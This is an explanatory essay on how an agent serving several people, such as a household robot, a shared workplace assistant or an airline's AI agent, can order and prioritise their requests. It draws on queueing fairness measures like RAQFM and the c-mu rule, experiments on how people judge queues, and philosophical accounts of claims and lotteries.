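# Serving several principals at once: how one agent should divide its attention and effort among people with competing claims

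## What does it mean for one agent to serve several people at once?

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, whom economists call its principal. Many agents have more than one. A nurse looks after a whole ward, a secretary works for two managers, and robots and AI systems increasingly take requests from everyone in a household, an office or a customer base. Such an agent cannot serve everyone first or give everyone their way when they want opposite things, so it needs some rule for dividing its time and settling conflicts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems in AI safety, uses the term "multi/single delegation" for several humans delegating to one AI system. Much of the earlier safety research had assumed one human and one system.

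Ideas about how an agent should divide its attention and effort come from several sources. Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines, and social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have begun to study groups as well as individuals. Companies that build AI systems also write rules about whose instructions count.

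### Three cases

Suppose three people share a home with a robot. One asks for a book from the study, and at the same time another asks for a mug from the kitchen. Later the first resident is hot and wants the living-room air conditioning on, but the third, who is sitting in that room with a cold, has asked for it to stay off. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models in situations much like these by putting them in charge of a simulated household robot. Real home robots are still unreliable. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids from the company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, on chores such as folding towels and making beds.

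Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant, already on sale, that joins a channel in the workplace chat program Slack. Everyone in the channel shares one Claude (the name of Anthropic's AI models), and anyone there can give it a task or continue a conversation that a colleague started. Anthropic's product team gets 65% of its code from an internal version. Cat Wu, who heads product for two of Anthropic's other tools, told Fortune (2026) that those tools were "very single player" by comparison. OpenAI's ChatGPT also has group chats.

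The third case is an airline's customer service agent on the evening a storm cancels forty flights. The callers do not know one another, and each hears only their own conversation. The airline takes no part in the calls, but its standing instructions shape all of them.

### Principals, third parties and claims

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, defines an agent's principals as those whose instructions it gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Both the airline and its callers qualify. The airline is also the operator, meaning the business or individual that deploys an AI system for others to use. A third party is someone who is affected by the agent's actions but is not a principal, such as the neighbour who hears the robot vacuuming at midnight. The agent should still care how third parties fare. If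 Claude negotiates for someone, the constitution wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

These are roles, and the same person can move between them. An Anthropic employee who sets up a deployment counts as an operator there. It isn't always obvious how many principals there are. *ARCHES* lets an institution count as a single stakeholder if its members agree well enough for an AI system to model them as one person, but leaves open when that holds. A couple who want the same things from their robot are in practice one principal, but they become two when they disagree, for example about the heating.

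A claim is a reason why a particular person is owed some of the agent's service. There are different kinds of claims, and most of them arise at once during the storm. One caller is stranded with a small child and badly needs help. Another bought the expensive ticket that promises faster service. A third has been on hold for an hour, and the airline told a fourth at noon that someone would call back by six. An allocation policy is the agent's rule for deciding whom to serve, when, how much, and whose wishes to follow. Examples include "first come, first served" and "do what the account holder wants". An agent whose designers never chose a policy still has one, but it may be a poor one, such as answering whoever spoke last.

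### One principal with company

Many assistants talk to several people while serving only one of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, distinguish this case from one in which each person is a principal. Suppose an assistant arranging a meeting for a manager writes to two colleagues, and one replies that Thursday is impossible. If the manager is the only principal, the reply is information that helps the assistant predict who will attend, and the manager may still choose Thursday. If the colleague is also a principal, the reply is a claim on the outcome, and the assistant should give it some weight even if the manager would rather ignore it.

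Today's language models tend to treat their task as serving a single principal, partly because of how developers build them. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual chat format has one slot for "the user", so messages from several people all go into that slot, labeled with their names. Training on human feedback then typically reduces preferences to one score. Neither the format nor the training gives the model a built-in way to represent who wants what, or what one person loses when another gains.

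Sometimes an agent should be loyal to only one person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) looks at agents that deal with other people on a principal's behalf, such as Pine AI, a service that disputes phone bills and cancels subscriptions. Such an agent would betray the customer if it tried to help whoever was on the line. It should not be even-handed between the customer and the phone company, though a mediator hired by both must be. So we have to establish who the principals are before asking how to divide the agent's effort fairly among them.

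One product can fall on either side of this distinction. In a direct message, Claude Tag runs on the individual's own account, with that person's connections to other software. In a channel, it runs on its own accounts, which an administrator sets up for that channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that when three engineers and a product manager are all steering the agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to use.

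*ARCHES* gives reasons to expect that systems with one principal will come to have several. Outsiders who see what a powerful system can do will want a share in controlling it, and makers who agreed while building it may later disagree about how to use it. That argument concerns systems far more powerful than a household robot, but a household robot comes to have several principals more directly when one person buys it and everyone in the house talks to it.

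### Dividing service and choosing a shared outcome

With the book and the mug, the robot is dividing service: both residents can have what they asked for, and it only has to decide whose request to handle first and how much effort to spend on each. With the air conditioning, it is choosing a shared outcome, because the living room can have only one temperature however much effort the robot spends. Setting a meeting time and wording an announcement that goes out in a team's name are also choices of a shared outcome.

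We can tell these two kinds of conflict apart by asking whether a second, identical agent would resolve them. If one person wants a book and another wants a mug, a second robot would help, because the robots could fetch both at once. If the two people want the thermostat at different temperatures, it wouldn't help, because the robots would only undo each other's work.

Kim and colleagues make much the same distinction. Under "multi-person requests", their robot has to remember who asked for what and deliver it to the right person. Conflicts between residents fall under "negotiation and persuasion", where the robot fails if it simply carries out one side's request. It must name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order for the requests, or a refusal. Negotiation and persuasion was among the three skills, out of 15 social skills, on which the tested models did worst, with pass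 rates between 63% and 68%, while the ten skills that include multi-person requests averaged about 82%. The comparison is rough because a negotiation episode often requires both the right words and the right action.

There are good reasons to treat dividing service and choosing a shared outcome as separate problems, even though one formula can cover both. A schedule is formally a shared outcome too, since if the book comes first, it comes first for the whole household. But when an agent divides service, each person mostly cares about their own wait and their own result, and the agent can make up tomorrow for a delay today. A shared outcome affects everyone at once, including people who asked for nothing, and a compromise may please nobody. The two problems therefore call for different tools. Queueing theory, for example, is very useful for managing waiting times but offers little help with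 choosing a thermostat setting.

Sometimes an agent can turn a shared outcome into a divisible one. In the air-conditioning episode, Kim and colleagues' correct reply is to offer to cool the hot resident's own room instead. In another episode, Margaret wants an open notebook left where it is because she is still checking some plans, but Arthur asks the robot to bring it so he can look up a departure time. The robot should leave it in place and suggest, for instance, that Arthur read it there. It helps to look for such a solution before weighing people's wishes against each other.

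### What is scarce

A robot has only one body, which limits what it can do at once. Kim and colleagues' simulator tracks what each hand holds and which body parts a running command occupies. Their robot can speak while it walks, because the two actions use different parts, but it cannot walk to two rooms at once. Objects and space in the house are also limited. In one episode, a resident asks for scissors and another resident picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches it. In another, someone on a phone call is standing in the doorway the robot needs. Failed attempts leave the robot with even less time, since failing to make a bed uses up minutes that another resident was waiting for.

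Software avoids the worst of this because it can run as many copies at once. Claude Tag gives every conversation thread its own isolated workspace, according to Anthropic, and the company's staff hand tasks to many Claudes in parallel. For quick questions, there can be almost no wait.

Other things stay shared however many copies are running. Administrators can cap what Claude Tag spends on tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers meter AI use, for the whole organisation and for each channel, so one team member's all-night project can leave less for the others. A channel that fills with long answers to one person becomes useless to everyone else. Two copies that edit the same file can overwrite each other, and an action such as publishing a new version of a website affects everybody, whoever asked for it.

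On the night of the storm, the airline can run enough copies of the agent to answer every call immediately, so nobody has to wait for its attention. But the callers still compete for seats on the morning flight, hotel vouchers, and the time of the human staff who handle the hardest cases, because copying the agent doesn't create more of them.

### The weighted sum and its limits

Yang and colleagues put the whole problem into one formula, which they use as the basis of Muses-Bench, a set of tests for AI models with several users. Leaving out some notation, it reads:

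maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), over all actions a in F

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, such as sending a reply, using a tool or disclosing information. *N* is the number of users. U₁(a) is the first user's utility, a number for how well the action serves that person's task and privacy. The weight w₁, which cannot be negative, sets how much that person's utility counts. F is the set of permitted actions, which two kinds of rule limit. Precedence rules forbid the agent to satisfy one person at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Access rules forbid it to reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

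An example with invented numbers shows how weights differ from precedence rules. A is the hot resident, B has the cold, and C is the third resident. Turning the living-room air conditioning on is worth 10 to A, 0 to B and 4 to C; leaving it off is worth 0, 8 and 2. With equal weights, "on" wins by 14 to 10. If B's weight rises above 1.5 while the others stay at 1, "off" wins. Cooling A's bedroom instead is worth 7, 8 and 3, so with equal weights it beats both with a total of 18. But if the household has agreed on a precedence rule that a sick person decides about the room they are resting in, "on" drops out of F, and it would stay out even if A valued it at 1,000.

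*Harness-MU* (2026) offers a related version that treats the core goals of the users with the highest authority as fixed constraints. It also splits the agent's action into a separate reply for each user and one common set of tool calls. This split fits the division between service and shared outcomes fairly well, because the agent can reply differently to each person, but any change it makes to the shared calendar applies to everyone.

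The formula assumes that the agent knows the utilities and that A's 10 and B's 8 are on the same scale. It also adds the utilities together, which is only one way to combine them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) also considers scoring an outcome by its worst-off person, and warns that people may misrepresent what they want in order to steer the robot.

Fixed weights create a subtler difficulty when people hold different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Nobody has seen the cake yet, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, so an even split gives each of them 20. Both would prefer the robot to promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each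 then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No fixed weights produce that policy, because nobody's utility depends on the cake's colour. A robot that puts weight w on Alice and 1 − w on Bob gives Alice everything if w is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if w is below one third, and otherwise cuts the cake in half, whether it is red or green. Ties at the two boundaries don't produce the policy either. Critch and Russell prove that, when principals hold different beliefs, the best policies shift weight over time towards whoever predicted the agent's observations better. The result assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and in the cake example the policy leaves one of them with nothing. In households and offices, most quarrels are about what people want rather than what is true, so fixed weights look like a reasonable place to start.

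The harder question is who sets the weights and the rules. Yang and colleagues describe their weights as "externally specified", so their formula does not determine them. In Claude Tag, an administrator decides what the agent may access in each channel, and what it can do there does not depend on who is asking. A channel member with no access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's settings allow that. The simulated users in Muses-Bench, by contrast, have authority levels from 1 to 10, and in its test of conflicting instructions the higher level prevails. Yang and colleagues do not recommend this for a real office. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on things like ownership and consent, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A home usually has no administrator to write such a policy, so the job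 may fall to the manufacturer, who has never met the residents, or to the resident who bought the robot, whose own claims are among those being weighed.

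## In what order should waiting requests be served?

An agent serving several people can often do everything they ask, but some of them have to wait. Queueing theory treats the agent as a server and the requests as jobs. The two facts about a job that matter most here are its seniority, which is how long it has been waiting compared with the others, and its service requirement, which is how much of the server's time it needs.

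Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all want help from a household robot. Ana asks first and needs 30 minutes, Ben asks a few seconds later and needs 5, and Chloe asks a few seconds after him and needs 10. The robot hears all three requests before it starts, and we assume for now that it moves between them instantly.

### Three orders of service

Under first come, first served, the robot works for Ana until minute 30, for Ben until minute 35 and for Chloe until minute 45. The argument for this order is that whoever has waited longest should go next. The rule is also easy to check, the robot doesn't need to estimate how long any job will take, and nobody who arrives later can delay someone who came earlier. The drawback is that Ben waits half an hour for a five-minute job.

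Under shortest job first, Ben finishes at minute 5, Chloe at 15 and Ana at 45. The average falls because the length of the first job counts in all three finishing times, the length of the second in two, and the length of the last in one. The finishing times add up to 3 × 30 + 2 × 5 + 10 = 110 minutes under first come, first served, but 3 × 5 + 2 × 10 + 30 = 65 under shortest job first. No other order gives a lower total, because whenever a longer job comes directly before a shorter one, swapping them delays the longer job by the shorter job's length but brings the shorter job forward by the longer job's length, which reduces the total.

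Equal sharing splits the robot's time evenly among everyone present. Computer scientists call this processor sharing, and computers approximate it by working on each program for a few milliseconds in turn. In the first 15 minutes, Ana, Ben and Chloe each get 5 minutes of help, which is all Ben needs. Ana and Chloe split the next 10 minutes, so Chloe finishes at minute 25. Ana has had 10 minutes of help by then and gets the robot to herself for the 20 minutes she still needs.

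| Finishing time in minutes | Ana (needs 30) | Ben (needs 5) | Chloe (needs 10) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 30 | 35 | 45 | 36.7 |
| Shortest job first | 45 | 5 | 15 | 21.7 |
| Equal sharing | 45 | 15 | 25 | 28.3 |

Equal sharing treats people equally, because at every moment each person gets as much of the robot's effort as anyone else. It also finishes short requests early, even if the robot doesn't know which ones are short. But Ben and Chloe each finish 10 minutes later than under shortest first, and Ana finishes no sooner. She gains only earlier progress, which is useful if she wants a job like sorting boxes, where partial results help, but not if she wants a cake baked.

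Serving the shortest request first has drawbacks that don't appear in a single round of three requests. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) discusses a version that interrupts the current job whenever a shorter one arrives. This gives the lowest possible mean response time, but computer systems rarely used it because designers often didn't know how long a task would take, worried about the extra work interruptions would cause, and feared that large tasks would wait indefinitely. If somebody in the house asks for a five-minute job every five minutes, Ana's 30-minute job never begins. People can also game the rule by understating how long a job will take or by splitting a long request into short ones.

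### Measuring fairness with RAQFM

*A resource-allocation queueing fairness measure* (Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak, 2004) proposes a measure of how unfairly a queue treats people, meant to reflect both their seniority and how much service they need. The measure, known as RAQFM, starts from the principle that everyone present deserves an equal share of the service at every moment. *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems* (Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak, 2008) traces this principle to the philosopher John Rawls and the idea that equally needy members of a group should share its resources equally.

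Let N(t) be the number of people present at time t, including anyone the robot is helping. Each of them then deserves 1/N(t) of the robot. If someone is actually getting service at rate σ(t), which is 1 when they have the whole robot and 0 when they are waiting, they are ahead or behind at that moment by σ(t) − 1/N(t). Adding this up from their arrival at time a to their departure at time d gives their discrimination, D. The service they receive over the whole stay equals their service requirement s, so

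D = s − ∫ 1/N(t) dt, with the integral running from a to d.

D is positive if the person got more than their share while they were there, and negative if they got less.

Under first come, first served, three people are present until minute 30, two until minute 35, and one until minute 45. Ana's fair share over her stay is 30 × 1/3 = 10 minutes of service. She receives 30, so her discrimination is +20. Ben's fair share is 10 + 5 × 1/2 = 12.5 minutes and he receives 5, so his discrimination is −7.5. Chloe's fair share is 12.5 + 10 = 22.5 minutes and she receives 10, so hers is −12.5. The same steps give the other rows below.

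| Discrimination in minutes | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 | −7.5 | −12.5 | 204.2 |
| Shortest job first | −6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| Equal sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, each row adds up to zero. Raz and colleagues prove that this always happens, because whatever one person gets above their share, others must lose. The average discrimination is therefore zero for every queue and can't be used to tell queues apart. They instead use the variance, which is the mean of the squared discriminations, though they note that the mean absolute value would also work.

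First come, first served, which many people regard as the model of a fair queue, does so badly because it favours long requests. Ana is entitled to only a third of the robot while she has all of it, so she gains two thirds of a minute for every minute she is served, or 20 minutes over 30 minutes of service. Raz and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule ignores how long requests are and never interrupts one, asking for more service can only raise a person's discrimination. They conclude that putting shorter jobs first is often justified by fairness as well as speed. In their calculations for queues with two types of customer, this order was fairer than first come, first served in many cases, but not all.

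There are good reasons not to treat a low RAQFM score as the goal. RAQFM defines fairness as equal sharing, so equal sharing's perfect score is not independent evidence in its favour. In the example, equal sharing scores better than shortest first, even though switching to it makes two people finish later and nobody finish earlier. I doubt Ben would see the extra 10 minutes as a gain in fairness.

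RAQFM also scores each visit separately, which suits strangers in a bank better than people who live together. Suppose Ana and Ben each want the robot for 10 minutes at eight every morning, and it alternates who goes first. Each morning one of them scores +5 and the other −5, so the variance stays at 25, even though each person's scores cancel out over any two consecutive mornings. Raz and colleagues describe a similar case with two types of customer, where neither type loses on average but the queue still counts as unfair. That seems right for strangers, but most households would say that taking turns had solved the problem.

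### Rival measures

Suppose three people arrive at minutes 0, 1 and 2, and each needs 10 minutes of an agent's time. If the agent serves them in order of arrival, they wait 0, 9 and 18 minutes. If it serves the third person before the second, they wait 0, 19 and 8 minutes. The mean wait is 9 minutes either way, but the variance rises from 54 to about 61. Avi-Itzhak and Levy (2004), in *On measuring fairness in queues*, used cases like this, where all jobs have the same length, to define order fairness, which depends only on whether people are served in the order they arrived. They started from axioms, including one that a schedule becomes less fair whenever two neighbours in line swap places so that the later arrival goes first. They found that, for a wide class of rules, the variance of waiting time can measure this kind of fairness.

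The variance of waiting time is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish unfair treatment from bad luck. For example, on Monday three people each ask for 10 minutes of work at the same time, and the robot divides its time equally among them, so they all finish at minute 30 after 20 minutes of waiting. On Tuesday, one person asks for 10 minutes of work and doesn't wait at all. The four waits have a variance of 75, although nobody waited longer than anyone else who was there at the same time. The robot could not have used Tuesday's idle hours to help on Monday.

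Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy (2005), in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance for measuring queue unfairness*, make this objection in general terms. A busy period runs from the moment a request reaches an idle server until the server is idle again. The variance of waiting time is not local to a busy period, because it also includes differences between busy periods, which no order of service could remove. RAQFM is local, and they show that it is the only local measure in a large class. RAQFM gives zero for both days in the example.

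Another approach is to compare slowdowns. A request's slowdown is the time from request to completion divided by the time the work itself takes. In the original example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have slowdowns of 1, 7 and 4.5 under first come, first served, 1.5, 1 and 1.5 under shortest first, and 1.5, 3 and 2.5 under equal sharing. Shortest first looks best by this measure.

In *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1*, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2003) were concerned that rules favouring small jobs might treat large ones unfairly. They call a rule fair at a given load if the expected slowdown, which is the time from arrival to completion divided by the job's length, is at most 1/(1 − ρ) for jobs of every size. The load ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. For a robot that is busy 80% of the time, the limit is 5, so five-minute requests should take no more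 than 25 minutes on average, including the wait, and 30-minute requests no more than 150. When requests arrive at random, equal sharing gives requests of every size an expected slowdown exactly at the limit. First come, first served fails the criterion because the average wait is the same for every request, which puts the slowdown of short enough requests above the limit.

However, Sandmann's *Analysis of a Queueing Fairness Measure* points out that the criterion ignores seniority. Consider a robot that switches to each new request as it arrives and returns to the old one only when the new one is done. A request for x minutes of work is interrupted, on average, a number of times proportional to x, and each interruption adds the same delay on average. Its expected time to completion is x/(1 − ρ), which is exactly the limit, so the rule passes. Yet most people would call it unfair if a shop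 assistant left them to serve each new customer who came in.

Sandmann's own measure counts grievances. A person has one for each later arrival who finishes before them, and one for each job at least as large as theirs that finishes before them. In the example, each of the three orders produces two grievances. Under first come, first served, Ben and Chloe have one each, because Ana's long job finishes before theirs. Under shortest first and equal sharing, Ana has both, because Ben and Chloe arrive after her and finish before her. The measure therefore doesn't favor any of the three orders, and choosing among them means deciding who should have the grievances.

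Over many requests, the number of grievances does depend on the rule. When arrivals are random, job lengths follow an exponential distribution and the server is busy 80% of the time, Sandmann's formulas give an average of 2 grievances per person under first come, first served and about 1.5 under shortest first. Always taking the newest arrival next, without interrupting anyone, gives 5.2. In simulations, however, shortest first spread the grievances less evenly, and Sandmann concludes that first come, first served may be preferable where equal treatment matters most.

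Sandmann also tests the measures against two principles. The seniority principle is that, between two people with equally long requests, it is fairer to finish the earlier arrival's first. The length principle is that, between two people who arrive together, it is fairer to finish the shorter request first. The variance of waiting time satisfies only the seniority principle. RAQFM satisfies that one too, but it is guaranteed to satisfy the length principle only when everybody in the queue arrives at the same time. Counting grievances fully satisfies both.

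*Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (2008), a survey of such measures, distinguishes fairness of the queue from fairness in general. The measures described here cover only the queue. They use arrival times and service requirements, so they don't account for whether Ben is in pain or whether the robot promised Chloe that she would be next.

### How people judge queues

Richard Larson of MIT, whose work is the source of much of the research on attitudes to waiting, argued in *Perspectives on Queues* (1987) that people may care more about other features of a queue than about the delay itself, and that customers can become infuriated when someone who came later is served first. He told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that when somebody gets ahead of you, you experience a "slip" and they experience a "skip". But customers tend to remember the slips and forget the skips. If that is right, an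 agent that lets people overtake one another at random will cause growing resentment, even though gains and losses balance.

Rafaeli, Barron and Haber (2002), in *The Effects of Queue Structure on Attitudes*, measured how fair a queue feels to people who are actually waiting in one. They recruited 146 students in Israel for a paid experiment and told them there would be a short wait first. They were in fact studying the wait, which lasted about 12 minutes. Each student moved an icon through an on-screen queue towards six service counters. The researchers randomly gave some students a single line feeding all six counters and the others six separate lines. They dropped 12 students who said they had not felt as if they were in line, leaving 134.

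On a scale from 1 to 7, students in the single line rated its fairness at 6.10 on average, against 4.58 in the separate lines, although the single line took 7 seconds longer. The 33 students in separate lines who saw a later arrival reach a counter before them gave an average rating of 4.14. The other 36 kept their place but still gave an average of only 4.99. They were treated the same as the students in the single line, but the layout gave them no assurance of this. For a robot or an AI assistant, this suggests that letting people see the queue could matter nearly as much as running it well.

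People also compare how long they waited with how long others did. Zhou and Soman (2008), in *Consumers’ Waiting in Queues*, asked 80 American students to imagine applying for a business licence that took 31 days. A classmate, Gary, applied later and waited either one week or three. When Gary got his licence after they did, the students rated their experience at 6.2 out of 9 if he had waited three weeks and 4.65 if he had waited one. When he got it before them, the ratings were about 3 in both cases. The length of Gary's wait therefore affected the ratings only when licences were issued in the order people had applied.

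The reason for an unequal wait matters too. In another of their studies, 74 students in Hong Kong imagined waiting 45 minutes for a restaurant table and being seated at the same time as two other groups. If tables had come free because diners left, it made no difference to the students whether those groups had also waited 45 minutes or had just walked in. If the restaurant had opened an extra seating area, they rated fairness at 5.58 when everyone had waited equally and 3.39 when the others had just arrived. Presumably they wondered why the restaurant had not opened the area sooner.

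Zhou and Soman advise businesses to let customers assume such differences are due to chance rather than tell them about the new seating area. That is poor advice for an agent that owes honesty to everyone in the queue. Also, their participants were reacting to written scenarios, and people may behave differently in an actual line.

Neither set of experiments shows whether Ana would mind Ben going first, because everyone in them had much the same request. The simulated customers each took about a minute at the counter, and everyone at the registration office wanted a licence. The evidence on short requests is thinner and mixed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cite supermarket express lanes as something shoppers accept as fair if people stick to the item limit. But Sandmann quotes a report of business travellers at a luggage carousel who felt wronged when people who had arrived later,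 but had no luggage, left before them. How someone gets ahead also seems to matter. In *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally*, customers were more satisfied when they encountered a person hired to hold someone's place than a paid express line.

Asking people whether they will wait longer may be the best way round the problem. *A Market for Time* (2003) reports a field experiment in which a stranger offered people in line up to $10 to let them cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers made agreement more likely, but few took the money. The people in line seem to have read the offer as a sign of how much the stranger needed the favour. A robot could similarly tell Ana that Ben needs only five minutes and ask whether he may go first. She could refuse, and if she agreed, she would be doing Ben a favour.

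### When the server has to walk

So far we have assumed that the robot switches between people instantly, which is nearly true for a computer. The textbook *Real Time Systems Design And Analysis* describes a program that needs 500 milliseconds of processing and runs in 40-millisecond slices, with a 1-millisecond switch at each slice. The 13 switches bring the total to 513 milliseconds, about 2.6% longer. When n programs take turns, each round adds n switches.

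A robot has to walk to switch from one person to another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are in three different rooms, each a minute's walk from the others, and the robot starts in Ana's. To divide its time equally among them, it has to take turns and choose how long each turn lasts.

| Finishing time in minutes | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Total walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 30 | 36 | 47 | 37.7 | 2 |
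| Shortest job first | 48 | 6 | 17 | 23.7 | 3 |
| Turns of 5 minutes | 50 | 11 | 29 | 30.0 | 5 |
| Turns of 1 minute | 70 | 27 | 49 | 48.7 | 25 |

With one-minute turns, the robot comes close to ideal equal sharing but wastes 25 minutes walking between people. Ana finishes 40 minutes later than under first come, first served, and even Chloe, who was last in line, finishes 2 minutes later. Only Ben finishes earlier, and he would finish much earlier still under shortest first.

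RAQFM would not reveal the time wasted on walking. Raz and colleagues recommend dividing up only the service that people receive at each moment. Nobody receives any while the robot is in the corridor, so nobody counts as falling behind. With one-minute turns, all three discriminations are within 20 seconds of zero. A designer who chose the policy with the lowest unfairness score could get a robot that spends over a third of its time walking, so any such score needs to be read alongside the finishing times.

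Longer turns reduce the waste. If a walk takes o minutes and a turn takes q, the robot spends o/(q + o) of its time walking while it keeps changing rooms. With a one-minute walk, that is half the time for one-minute turns and a sixth for five-minute turns. Reducing it to a tenth requires nine-minute turns, which are longer than Ben's whole request and nearly as long as Chloe's. Equal sharing is then almost the same as first come, first served, except that Ana has to pause for the other two.

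Interrupting a job can add more work than the extra walking. The robot may have to put down what it is holding, and a half-made bed or a pan left on the stove may need extra work when it returns. Equal sharing suits long jobs that are useful even when partly done, such as tidying several rooms. It doesn't suit fetching a book, which helps no one until the book arrives. Because the robot has to walk between jobs, it also has reason to consider where people are as well as when they asked. If Ben and Chloe are both in the kitchen, serving them one after the other saves a trip, and the extra delay for anyone waiting elsewhere may be small.

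## When may some people be served ahead of others?

On the night of the storm, the airline's AI agent passes the hardest cases to a few human staff and has to decide who goes first. The parent with the small child could claim priority because of need, and the passenger whose ticket promises faster service could claim it because of payment. A third caller, who flies every week and spends more with the airline than most of the others put together, could claim it because of their value to the business. A fourth could claim it because of vulnerability, since they are 82 and can't use the airline's app.

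### The c-mu rule

Shortest job first minimises the total time people spend waiting, but it treats every minute of waiting as equally bad. The c-mu rule also accounts for how bad waiting is for each person. The agent first serves the person with the highest *c* × *μ*, where *c* is the harm done by each minute that person waits and *μ* (mu) is the service rate, which is 1 divided by the expected service time.

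Suppose caller A loses 4 units a minute while waiting and needs 20 minutes of the agent's time, while caller B loses 1 unit a minute and needs 2 minutes. Dividing each caller's loss per minute by the minutes they need gives 4/20 = 0.2 for A and 1/2 = 0.5 for B, so B goes first. A then waits 2 minutes and loses 8 units. If A went first, B would wait 20 minutes and lose 20. A should go first only if A loses more than 10 units a minute.

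As with shortest job first, the general argument compares two neighbours in the queue, whose waiting costs per minute are c₁ and c₂ and whose service times are s₁ and s₂. Serving the first person first costs c₂s₁, because the second waits s₁ minutes. The opposite order costs c₁s₂, so the first order costs less whenever c₁/s₁ is greater than c₂/s₂. Raz and colleagues, citing a 1961 textbook by Cox and Smith, note that the rule is also optimal when new people keep arriving, provided that staff finish each job they start and that costs rise steadily with time.

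The loss from waiting often comes all at once, at a deadline. Suppose two callers need 10 minutes of help each. One will lose a hotel room worth 240 unless helped within 12 minutes, and the other will lose a flight worth 900 unless helped within 30. An agent that spreads each loss evenly over the time left gets 20 a minute for the hotel and 30 a minute for the flight, so it serves the flight caller first and the hotel caller loses the room. Serving the hotel caller first would get both callers help in time, so an agent has to consider the deadlines themselves when losses depend on them.

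Announcing a priority rule can also change who joins the queue. If the people most harmed by waiting go first, more of them will join and fewer of the others will. The rule may then do more harm than good overall, even though it was right for the people already waiting.

A traditional phone queue can rarely use the c-mu rule, because it records only when someone called and perhaps which number they dialled. An AI agent can roughly estimate both *c* and *μ* by asking callers, while they wait for a human, what has happened, what another hour's delay would do and whether a deadline is near. It still has to decide what *c* should measure. The parent with the child may come first if *c* is the harm to the caller, but the frequent flyer probably will if it is the revenue the airline stands to lose.

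### Need, vulnerability, payment and business value

Need is the strongest of the four grounds when waiting makes things worse. The agent should rank callers by the harm that delay adds rather than by the size of their problems. A passenger fighting over a refund of 3,000 euros has a bigger problem than one whose hotel is about to give away a 100-euro room, but another hour will hardly change the refund. The agent can only learn how much harm a delay would add by asking, and some callers will exaggerate.

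Vulnerability is partly a sign of need. An hour on hold is worse for an 82-year-old who can't use the app and has no other way to rebook than for someone who can rebook online in the meantime. But age is a rough guide. A healthy 66-year-old who wants a copy of a receipt has little reason to go ahead of a 40-year-old with a toddler and nowhere to sleep. A fixed category is easy to apply and spares people from having to justify their need to a machine. It makes most sense as a tie-breaker, or where the agent can't find out much about individual needs.

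Passengers who paid for faster service have a claim to it that others don't, because the airline promised it to them. Willingness to pay can also show who minds waiting most, but it is a poor measure when incomes differ. A student facing a night on the airport floor may suffer more from a delay than an executive in a hotel, yet be able to pay less to avoid it.

Whether paid priority harms others depends on how the business provides it. If the extra money pays for more staff, everyone may wait less. If staffing stays the same, each customer who pays to move up pushes somebody else back. A business that wants to maximise revenue may even slow down its cheaper service deliberately to make the expensive one look worth the price. This is a particular worry with AI agents, because they needn't keep anybody waiting. A business that makes other callers wait for one is creating a shortage, rather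 than charging for quick access to human staff who are already scarce.

Ordinary customers often dislike paid priority. A VIP ticket that let holders skip the lines at Universal Studios Hollywood drew negative reactions, and when the US patent office proposed faster reviews for an extra fee in 2010, some critics argued that this would harm independent inventors. The experiments are less clear-cut, because payment alone can't explain why customers in *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally* disliked the express line more than the hired place-holder. Somebody had paid to avoid waiting in both cases. A slow line next to idle capacity might also provoke the resentment that Zhou and Soman found over the restaurant's extra seating area.

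A customer's value to the business is a weaker reason to serve them first, because the airline doesn't owe a frequent flyer faster help merely for being profitable. If the airline has promised priority through a loyalty scheme, the passenger has a claim to it. Otherwise, the reason for priority is the airline's own interest. That interest counts for something, since the airline is one of the agent's principals and may reasonably decide which customers get an extra courtesy, but it is a poor reason to leave a stranded child waiting.

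### Broome on claims and lotteries

According to the philosopher John Broome, a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly*, a defence of the theory, begins with the theory's only principle for claims of equal strength, which is to treat them equally. If two people have equal claims to one hotel voucher, the agent can't split the room, so it should hold a lottery that gives each person the same chance as a substitute for equal satisfaction. When claims differ in strength, Broome thinks fairness can call for a weighted lottery, in which a claim twice as strong gets twice the chance.

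A weighted lottery can conflict sharply with minimising total cost. Suppose A's and B's claims to go first are proportional to their costs of waiting. A's claim is then four times as strong, so the lottery puts A first 80% of the time. The expected cost is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6, more than twice the 8 that the c-mu rule achieves. The c-mu rule favours B because B is quick to help, but that doesn't mean the airline owes B more.

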